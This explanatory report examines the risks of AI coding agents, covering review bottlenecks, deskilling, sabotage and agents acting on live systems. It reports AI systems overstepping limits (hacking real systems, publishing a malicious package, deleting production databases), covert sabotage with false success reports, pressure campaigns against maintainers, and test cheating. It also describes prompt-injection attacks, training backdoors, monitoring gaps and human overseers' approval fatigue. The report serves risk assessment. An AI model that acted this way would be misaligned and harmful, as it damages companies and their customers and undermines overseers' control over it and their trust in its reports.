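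New reviewers are also hard to find. At the firms in the November version, someone who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, and newly hired engineers need time to gain that knowledge. According to Woodruff, the researchers' model predicts that software output will rise by 58% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341% if review speeds up as much as coding has. Woodruff worries that the difference will tempt managers to weaken review by approving more changes automatically or setting targets for how fast a change must merge.

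Such a policy would shorten review times, but so would better tools or smaller changes, and a manager who looked only at speed could not tell which was responsible. An organization could also let AI systems do more of the reading, but in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), three GPT reviewers each accepted between 68% and 82% of their own wrong code.

### What happens to reviewers who no longer write code

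Most of today's reviewers learned to judge code by writing it. They also learned how their company's software works by reading small changes from colleagues, which Osmani describes as an unplanned side effect of review. If agents write nearly everything, fewer people will gain either kind of knowledge, and those who have it may lose it.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), published by Anthropic, reports an experiment on how AI assistance affects learning. The researchers asked 52 mostly junior engineers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the other group, and was not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, the skill that reviewers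 need most.

Participants who asked the assistant to explain ideas scored much better than those who had it write the code for them. But participants chose how to use it, so the higher-scoring group may have been keener to learn. The experiment also covered only one short session with a chat assistant. Engineers who hand whole tasks to agents might learn even less about the code, or might spend the time they save on understanding the design.

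Nobody in that experiment had an established skill to lose. The closest evidence on experienced professionals comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied highly experienced Polish doctors who had begun to use AI to help them find growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the months afterward. The study compared two periods without assigning doctors or patients at random, so other changes may have contributed to the decline.

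Losing some coding skill may not stop people from getting useful work out of an agent. Anthropic found in its economic research that people's success with Claude Code depended on how well they understood the problem, not on whether they had trained as programmers. People who were proficient in their field did almost as well as experts. Finding a fault that the agent has left behind is a different task. The web shop's manager knows that customers should see only their own invoices, but to find out whether the page enforces that rule, the manager would have to read the code or think of trying another customer's invoice number.

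Any loss of skill would take years to show in company records. Chen and Stratton studied reviewers between 2021 and 2026. These reviewers had mostly become engineers when people still wrote the code, and they usually reviewed programs they already knew. The study's results are good evidence that such reviewers can cope with a moderate increase in agents' work, but the next generation of reviewers may have written little code and may have to judge programs that no person has ever fully understood.

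## Whether a coding agent would insert sabotage

Nobody has publicly documented a coding agent deliberately sabotaging code for its own reasons during ordinary commercial work. But agents have broken into real companies' systems during security tests, and in one simulation an agent secretly ruined its own team's experiment. Outsiders have also slipped harmful instructions into commercial coding tools, which is probably the more immediate danger for most companies.

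### Where deliberate harm could come from

Suppose the agent that built the web shop's invoice page left out the ownership check on purpose. It might have done so because its aims conflict with the company's. AI developers call a model "misaligned" when its goals or behavior differ from what they intended. A misaligned agent might object to a project, decide that refusing openly would not stop it, and secretly sabotage the work.

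The model might instead have a hidden tendency from training, without any wider plan. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with a deliberate flaw when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not remove this behavior. The researchers created the tendency themselves, but someone who tampered with an AI developer's training data might be able to do the same. A company that tested such a model without the trigger, in this case the year 2024, would find nothing wrong.

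An outsider can also cause harm through prompt injection. The manager's request, the codebase and any web page the agent opens all reach the model as text, and the model has to infer which parts are instructions to follow. An attacker could send the web shop a bug report that also tells the agent to copy the shop's passwords to an outside address. Language models have no defense against this as reliable as the placeholders that prevent SQL injection.

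Instruction files make an even better target, because agents are supposed to follow them. Pillar Security (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, hid commands in such a file using invisible characters. Cursor then added the attacker's script to a web page without mentioning it to the user. Later that year, a hacker got a prompt to delete users' files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant (Cox, 2025, *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*). Amazon said the attack affected no customers' resources. Copying can spread a poisoned file widely, just as it spread the instruction to install `react-codeshift` to 237 repositories.

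### Why a deliberate fault costs more than an accidental one

An accidental fault can occur anywhere, so it escapes at the average rate for the whole codebase. A saboteur can choose where to put a fault, so it escapes at the rate of the weakest check. Suppose the web shop's checks work as follows (the figures are invented):

| Part of the codebase | Share of changes | Share of faults the checks catch |
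|---|---|---|
| Pages that customers use | 60% | 98% |
| Internal tools | 30% | 90% |
| Scripts that build and release the software | 10% | 60% |

If accidental faults are equally common in all three parts, the checks catch 91.8% of them (0.6 × 98% + 0.3 × 90% + 0.1 × 60%) and miss 8.2%. A saboteur who puts a fault in the release scripts has a 40% chance of getting it past the checks, about five times the average for accidental faults.

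The saboteur can also choose a place where the loss would be large, such as a release script, which often has access to the keys to live systems. If an average escaped fault costs $20,000 and a flaw that exposes those keys costs $2 million, the expected loss is $1,640 for each accidental fault and $800,000 for each deliberate one. A company with 200 accidental faults in 10,000 changes would expect to lose $328,000 from them. One sabotage attempt per 24,000 changes would roughly double that expected loss.

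An agent that makes hundreds of changes can also attempt sabotage more than once. If each attempt has a 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 78%. An employee who tried this would risk dismissal after the first failure, but if an agent's flaw looked like an honest mistake, a reviewer would probably just ask the agent to fix it.

These figures are for a saboteur who knows which checks are weak. A coding agent can often find this out because the test settings are in the codebase it reads. An outsider who writes a prompt injection usually knows less about the company, but can try the same attack on thousands of other companies. A hidden tendency from training may produce flaws without any choice of target, so they could escape detection at close to the average rate. However, every customer's copy of the model would have the same tendency.

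### How training can lead to sabotage

Rewarding models for passing tests sometimes teaches them to cheat. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) examines where this can lead. Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training where the cheats worked.

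Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, although the researchers had not trained it to do any other harm. When they asked it to help build a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated but misbehaved much less elsewhere.

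Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 describes the cheating model as generally prone to misbehavior rather than committed to one goal, because its conduct varied across settings. Anthropic also says it uses the remedy in its highest-risk training. The experiment shows that ordinary cheating can lead to sabotage, though the researchers made the cheating unusually easy to learn.

*CrowdStrike Researchers Identify Hidden Vulnerabilities in AI-Coded Software* (2025) reports a possible hidden tendency in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was already public. The model normally wrote vulnerable code for 19% of the security company's test requests. The share rose to 27.2% when a request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location had no bearing on the programming task.

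CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that the flaws might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political rules. If so, they are not sabotage in the strict sense, since no person intended them and the model may not have either. They could still harm a company, and an average security score would not show that some customers get worse code than others. DeepSeek-R1 is almost two years old, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

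### Anthropic's argument that the risk is very low

Anthropic has published its reasons for believing that its models are unlikely to commit serious sabotage. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the models in use that summer as very low, though "not fully negligible". In early 2026, the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 rated the risk as "very low but not negligible".

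That report assesses the risk that a model with extensive access inside a powerful organization, such as an AI developer or a government, misuses that access in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The model might leave a secret way into a system for future models, tamper with their training data, or distort the results of safety research. The report excludes cases in which people's harmful intentions play a central role, which rules out most prompt injection. It also excludes smaller losses. A model that deliberately exposed a web shop's invoices would be a disaster for the shop, but not a catastrophe in Anthropic's sense. A company therefore cannot treat the report's verdict as an estimate of its own risk.

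Anthropic first argues that a model would probably lack a motive for sabotage, because normal training is unlikely to give it consistent, dangerous goals. Opus 4.6 was similar to Opus 4.5, which many customers had used without warning signs. Anthropic also asked Opus 4.5 to score nearly every training exercise from 0 to 100 for how much it might encourage a model to seek power or pursue sweeping goals, and none scored above 18. When Anthropic's researchers tried to create misaligned models, they found it hard to produce one that was consistently or subtly misaligned. Anthropic also tested Opus 4.6 in simulated scenarios, examined its internal workings and monitored its use, and found no evidence of dangerous goals.

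Anthropic considers it very unlikely that Opus 4.6 could hide dangerous goals from all this testing. It also argues that the model could not reason in secret or carry out long plans well enough to do ambitious harm while safeguards were in place. These safeguards include automatic monitoring of agents' sessions and pull requests, and security controls that protect the files containing the model.

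If a model acquires a dangerous goal only in rare situations, Anthropic's tests might not include those situations. Anthropic is therefore less sure about this case and relies more on safeguards. It also warns that the comparison with earlier models cannot show that all future models will be safe.

The conclusion depends on how closely people supervise the work. Anthropic considers serious harm very unlikely if models cannot do complex tasks reliably and people review their work heavily. It considers such harm "highly plausible" if models routinely do the work of senior engineers with very little oversight, though the likelihood would still depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. Anthropic has since moved toward lighter human oversight, as some changes to Claude Code do not need a person's approval.

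### Where METR disagrees

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, reviewed the argument in March 2026. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals.

One of METR's two main objections was that the alignment tests might not be sensitive enough. Models can often recognize an artificial test and may behave better when they do. METR also knew of misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed, so it suspected there was more. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. On a separate set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR cautions that it did not compare the two models under identical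 conditions. It also noticed that Opus 4.6 often made excuses for incomplete work, such as calling a result "directionally correct".

METR also objected that Anthropic had little evidence for the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Anthropic reported that none believed it could, but five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their minds after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thinks the follow-up may have pressured them.

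These objections did not change METR's overall conclusion, partly because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. METR said it would have been less confident without that record. It recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of its internal Claude Code use instead of 10%, and use several models for important reviews so that one model might catch what another missed.

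### The latest verdict and outsiders' access

Anthropic has since raised its estimate. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to July 15, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic noted that the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating.

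The argument changed along with the rating. The earlier argument centered on the absence of dangerous goals. The August report separately claims that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and it calls severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not discovered "very unlikely". If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the claim that no such model exists, which is close to the claim METR doubted in March.

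Outsiders can check this argument only as far as Anthropic lets them. For the March review, METR read the unredacted report and asked more than two dozen questions. The exchange led Anthropic to revise its draft, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. But Anthropic could veto the review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was subject to the same veto and relied only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic did not redact anything, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during its check.

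Anthropic later gave METR more access, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto the reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data about a different danger, that AI could rapidly speed up AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

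Some other developers have also given outsiders access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally. Ordinary customers have no comparable access to the models they buy, so they depend on reviews like these.

### What agents have done to real systems

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to find a secret piece of data on a fictional company's computers. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but an outside company had set up the tests incorrectly and left the connection open. Anthropic had also turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking, as is standard in such tests. The models used basic methods, such as exploiting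 weak passwords, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI. It needed an email address to register, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, then found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package. One leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to get into a real security company's database. For a web shop, this is the same danger as slopsquatting, except that the attacker here was an AI model.

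In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it realized they were real.

Anthropic first explained the incidents as largely operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation because it relied too much on what the models wrote about themselves. Its researchers had restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and added clues that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm, but it continued the attack until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and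 that it was reckless in pursuing its task. Anthropic did not find that the model had tried to conceal anything or had any goal beyond the exercise.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the same model took severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, both always wrote that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case, so the rates may not apply to real systems.

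In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a similar challenge, again without the usual safeguards, and deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

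In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused the change and that AISI found no resulting harm. The Record quotes AISI as saying that its own test design had contributed "to some degree", but that the agent showed signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors".

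AISI replayed the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real work. Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

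### Recklessness, cheating and sabotage

In both sets of incidents, the models were trying to complete their assigned task. They were reckless, meaning that they accepted harm to others as a way to finish the work. An agent that cheats is also trying to get its work accepted, but it makes unfinished work look finished, for example by changing a test so that faulty code passes. A saboteur works against the people who assigned the task, and usually hides that it is doing so.

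The distinction matters when a company chooses its defenses. A clear limit or a better test may stop a reckless or cheating agent, because its goal is still to have the work accepted, but a saboteur would try to get around them. The distinction matters less to the victim of an attack. If the maintainer had accepted Mythos 5's code, everyone who used the project would have received a deliberate flaw, whatever the model was trying to achieve.

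In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These figures do not measure sabotage or predict how often an agent will cheat on everyday tasks. But the worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, so a company can greatly reduce the risk of cheating by choosing its model carefully. MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment gives another reason to prefer models that rarely cheat.

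The clearest example of covert sabotage by a commercial model comes from a simulation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as agents in a fictional AI company. In the scenario, the agent had objected to an experiment that would make a model less able to report on its own inner states, and its manager had overruled it. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that if it canceled the experiment, the team would restart it. It noticed that the training program would load a file from a temporary folder without checking it, so it put a file full of zeros there. The experiment ran for three hours and changed nothing, and Gemini reported that it had succeeded. It admitted what it had done only when the manager asked directly about unreported changes.

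Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 did so in 1 of 20, by making an unauthorized backup, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs combined. Most models sometimes interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but told the team.

The researchers had searched for scenarios that would provoke this behavior and refined this one partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results do not rank the models fairly. Gemini also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. Still, the simulation shows that at least one commercial model can find an unguarded step, exploit it and conceal the result without being told to. The low numbers for other models are only moderately reassuring, since a model that sabotages 10% of runs would have about a 12% chance of sabotaging none of 20.

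An agent has also acted against someone outside a test. Lynch and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published an article attacking him to make him reverse the decision. The attack was not covert and did not damage any code.

### Whether the lack of known cases is reassuring

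A skeptic can make a good case that companies should worry about other things, such as the ordinary vulnerabilities that appear in agents' code all the time. Most professional developers now use coding agents every week, yet there is no public record of an agent secretly sabotaging a customer's code on its own initiative. The models that attacked real systems had been instructed to carry out a cyberattack and lacked their normal safeguards. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI said that its test did not reflect how customers use Mythos 5. Newer models also behave better in the replays.

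The weakness in this case is that successful sabotage would leave little to record. Someone who found the missing check on the invoice page would probably call it a bug and fix it. Even an investigation might not show whether the flaw was deliberate. The agents that Sun and colleagues tested seldom mentioned flaws unprompted, even ones they could identify when asked. An agent can therefore stay silent about a flaw without intending harm, and its code would look much the same as code from an agent that did intend harm.

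Anthropic's own search shows that a developer can easily miss even unconcealed misconduct. Its first scan covered about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. A fourth had happened in January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning on the incidents, the monitor missed the one involving Mythos 5 because it classified the environment as simulated, based on the model's reasoning. Models in general are also becoming harder to monitor because they can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

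A company's own clean record is limited evidence that sabotage is rare. If the company finds no sabotage in 10,000 changes and would have recognized every case, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000. That limit is still about seven times the rate at which sabotage would cost the web shop as much as all its accidental faults. To rule out that lower rate with the same confidence, the shop would need about 73,000 changes with no sabotage found, or about 730,000 if it would recognize only one case in ten as deliberate.

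Anthropic merges that many changes in less than a month, so large developers could in principle learn much from their own records. But they would have to know how often they recognize sabotage, which they can measure only by planting disguised flaws and counting how many are noticed. Even then, a clean record at one company would be weak evidence against a tendency that appears only in certain circumstances, like the one CrowdStrike found.

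Covert sabotage by today's commercial agents is probably rare, as the skeptic argues. But the evidence does not show that it is rare enough to ignore where one flaw could ruin a company, especially if nobody reads the code. The skeptic cannot dismiss prompt injection for lack of known cases, because the attack on Amazon's assistant reached an official release. A company can limit the harm from both sabotage and prompt injection by controlling what an agent reads and what it can change.

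## When agents can act on live systems

The agent that wrote the web shop's invoice page could only propose a change, so its mistake had to get through tests, review and a staged release before it could affect all customers. Many companies also let agents run commands on live systems, which engineers call "production". A wrong command there takes effect immediately, and undoing a code change may not repair the damage. Agents have deleted the live databases of at least two companies. Both got their data back, but only because the firms that hosted it still had copies.

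### Proposing a change and making one

A program gets access to a service by sending a credential, such as a password or a token (a long string of characters that works like a password). The service checks whether the credential is valid and permits the request, but not whether the request is wise. When an agent sent the cloud hosting company Railway a command to delete a customer's data, Railway's systems treated it like a command from any other program, according to the company's own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

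Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 changes, and tests and review catch 95% of those mistakes, so one change in 20,000 does harm. If the same agent sends commands straight to the live system, no test or reviewer checks them first, so one command in 1,000 does harm unless something outside the agent blocks it.

An agent that can only propose changes can sometimes still alter live systems. Many teams list the servers and databases they want in a file, and software then creates or deletes them to match. An agent that edits this file can delete a database through a pull request, especially if the team merges such changes automatically. A company therefore has to know what happens after a merge as well as which credentials its agents hold.

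### What a rollback cannot undo

Teams can roll back code in minutes because they keep every earlier version of it. Those versions do not include customers' data, which changes all day.

To recover deleted data, a team needs a backup, and the backup won't include anything added after it was made. If the web shop takes 600 orders a day and makes a backup at midnight, a deletion at 6 p.m. loses the records of about 450 orders. Wrong data can be harder to repair than missing data. If an agent corrupts the stock records and nobody notices for three days, restoring the old backup would also erase 1,800 genuine orders, so the team would have to find and correct the bad entries one by one.

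If an agent leaks a password or token, the company can replace it so that the old one stops working. But an intruder with a powerful token may have already created other tokens, and the company can't take back any data the intruder copied. That data may include details customers can't change, such as their birth dates and medical histories.

Completed transactions are also permanent in practice. If an agent lists a $100 coat at $1 and 500 people buy it, the shop can correct the price in seconds, but it must then either give up $49,500 in revenue or cancel 500 orders and deal with the complaints. A refund compensates for the original transaction without erasing it, and a sent email can't be recalled.

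Anthropic found that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, but at that rate a company whose agents take a million actions a month would still have about 8,000 irreversible ones. Most would be harmless, such as an email that someone wanted to send, but rollback would not protect the company from the harmful ones.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent deleted records on more than 1,200 business executives. The customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, had told it not to change anything without permission. The agent then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked. An agent that causes damage can therefore also be wrong about whether the damage is reversible.

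The other case occurred in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, sent the hosting provider Railway a single command that deleted the live database and its attached backups. The deletion took nine seconds and the disruption lasted more than 30 hours, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. Some of PocketOS's clients effectively could not do business during that time.

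The agent deleted a Railway customer's data without being asked to. Abdelwahab writes that it was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found a Railway token stored on the user's computer and decided that deletion was a reasonable step. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway already offered narrower tokens, but it admits its setup process did not make the right choice obvious. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but the agent used an older route that deleted data immediately.

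Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* reports that Railway first indicated it could not recover the database or its backups, but then restored the data, apparently in full. Railway keeps copies at another site in case of disasters such as a fire. It has since applied the 48-hour delay to every route and also delayed the deletion of backups.

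Neither case seems to have caused a permanent loss of data, which partly supports the low-risk view. But PocketOS's clients still lost more than a day, and PocketOS depended on copies it did not control. Both cases became public because the customers wrote about them. Companies that delete their own data have little reason to write about it, so two cases are almost no evidence of how often this happens.

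### What happened at Amazon

The evidence about Amazon is harder to judge because it comes mostly from unnamed employees, leaked documents and Amazon itself, which sells the agent involved. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had been down for 13 hours in December 2025. According to GeekWire, the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

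Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", which could have caused the same problem with any tool. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had contacted Amazon about it. Kiro requests authorization before acting by default, but the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected", according to an Amazon comment quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

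Both sides therefore agree that Kiro was involved, that Cost Explorer went down and that someone had too much access. In its statement, Amazon did not address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. The two sides disagree mostly about what counts as the cause, but their explanations could both be true, since an agent can choose an action that excessive permissions allow. The newspaper also reported an earlier incident involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that it had happened in another part of the company.

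A second dispute followed in March, after Amazon's shopping site failed several times in a week. In one failure, customers could not complete purchases for about six hours. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, from the Financial Times, describes a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, that required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the note linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the note, and that the reference to AI was deleted before the meeting.

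Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error spread further than it should have. The company also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

The two accounts of AI's role partly cover different periods, since the deleted passage linked AI to a pattern going back months, while Amazon counted the outages of a single week. Amazon could be right about that week without disproving the draft, and it has not published the records needed to determine AI's role. Amazon still says an AI tool was involved in one outage, although an engineer who read the old wiki directly might have made the same mistake. Limiting the agent's credentials would not have helped in that incident,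 because a person took the action.

The reported note and Amazon's denial directly conflict on the approval rule. Roytburg also cites documents obtained by CNBC in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 important systems, with two reviews before each change goes live. If the two-review requirement applies to everyone's changes, Amazon could have tightened its approvals without adding a rule specifically for AI.

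Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* criticizes Amazon for pushing its staff to use AI and then blaming them when something breaks, though it does not consider AI coding tools uniquely dangerous or Amazon's outages unusual. An organization that attributes every such incident to "user error" will also find it harder to learn how often its agents contribute.

### Outages with other causes

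Suspicion of agents can also go too far. When several large systems failed within days in November 2026, many people online blamed AI. The companies' own accounts point elsewhere:

- **Microsoft.** Microsoft (2026) blamed the hidden bug it had installed in July and, as Windows Central's *"We are deeply sorry" Microsoft apologizes for major outage* reports, said that AI agents were not involved.
- **US air traffic.** The Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. L3Harris, the contractor responsible for the agency's network, found that two kinds of router were incompatible and had flooded the network with messages (Burke (2026), *L3Harris Technologies*).
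- **Chase and United Airlines.** The bank blamed an internal software bug. The airline mentioned only a technology problem, which is too vague to support any theory, according to the causes collected by Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*.

Engadget reports that Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software for the much larger AWS outage of October 2025, which disrupted services such as Snapchat and Venmo for 15 hours. Kiro was not involved in that outage either.

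Companies have an interest in clearing their AI tools of blame, but nobody has produced evidence against these explanations. The week was less unusual than it seemed. Walker reports that users of the tracking site Downdetector filed nearly six million US problem reports in seven days, the most in a year, yet there were only three major outages in 30 days, compared with a typical five. AI may have contributed indirectly, because companies are hurrying to fix flaws that AI models can now find and exploit, and hurried fixes can break things. This is plausible but hasn't been established for any of these outages.

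Ordinary automation can also delete things on a large scale. In February 2026, a cleanup job at the internet company Cloudflare treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses, causing a six-hour disruption (Haranas (2026), *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*). This supports Amazon's point that any tool with too much power can do serious damage.

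### Whether permissions are the real problem

Amazon's defense and Siddiqi's explanation of the Replit deletion both lead to the reply that the problem was the agent's permissions, not the agent itself. Under the security principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its task requires. The PocketOS case fits this reply well, because a token limited to a test environment would not have let the agent delete the live database, however badly it reasoned.

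Accidents can happen with any tool, but an agent may be more likely than a person to misuse the same permission. The PocketOS token did no harm until an agent found it and used it for an unrelated purpose. Abdelwahab says that a person who runs a command knows why, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. People also tend to stop and ask for help when they realize they have made a mistake, while agents often keep going. These are a hosting company's impressions rather than measurements, but if they are right, permissions that were safe enough for staff may be too broad for agents.

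Least privilege also doesn't stop an agent from misusing a permission it needs. An agent that maintains the web shop's database has to be able to change it, so it can also make harmful changes. Other controls have to guard against those.

A sandbox limits what an agent can do without approval. By default, OpenAI's Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it cannot use the network. Under these limits, the PocketOS agent could still have read the token, but it could not have sent the deletion command without approval. But useful work often requires leaving the sandbox, for instance to download documentation, and someone must decide each time whether to allow it.

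Requiring a second person's approval works well for rare and dangerous actions, if the approver can see exactly what the command will do and to which system. Amazon added mandatory peer review for access to production after the Kiro incident. Approval works badly for small, frequent requests. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak, writing for Cursor's maker, argue that people stop reading approval prompts carefully after seeing enough of them.

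OpenAI found that the prompts also led people to remove protections (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Some users switched to "Full Access" mode, which has no sandbox. A sizable minority of OpenAI staff who used Codex had permanently allowed every command beginning with "python". Since Python can run almost any program, this allows nearly everything. One person had given Codex standing permission to launch another copy of itself with the protections off.

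In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, in which a separate agent decides whether an action may run outside the sandbox. The agent considers the user's request, the company's security policy and the action's likely effect. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed a decision. Auto-review approved 713 of those and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Overall, OpenAI reports about 200 times fewer stops for human approval with Auto-review.

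A person who spent 15 seconds on each of the 720 decisions would need three hours. Only about 1% of the decisions led to a rejection, and Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers missed 30% of the objects they were looking for when those objects were that rare. A person who clicks "approve" 700 times may provide much less protection than you would expect from the number of prompts.

OpenAI calculated the approval rate of about 99% from requests that users had approved, so it shows that Auto-review seldom blocks what people want, not how well it stops dangerous actions. To measure safety, the researchers used artificial dangerous cases. Auto-review rejected 90.3% of those in which an agent went too far in pursuing its task, for example by deleting data or weakening security. It also rejected 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or send data out. The rate for prompt injections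 fell to 90.2% when the researchers included attempts to destroy or alter data, though they considered most of the missed cases minor.

If an overeager agent made 100 dangerous requests like those in the test, Auto-review would approve about ten and Full Access would allow all 100. A tired person might approve 30, if Wolfe and colleagues' miss rate applied to this very different task. Auto-review is probably safer for people who would otherwise turn the protections off or approve everything, but a team that carefully read every prompt could become less safe by adopting it.

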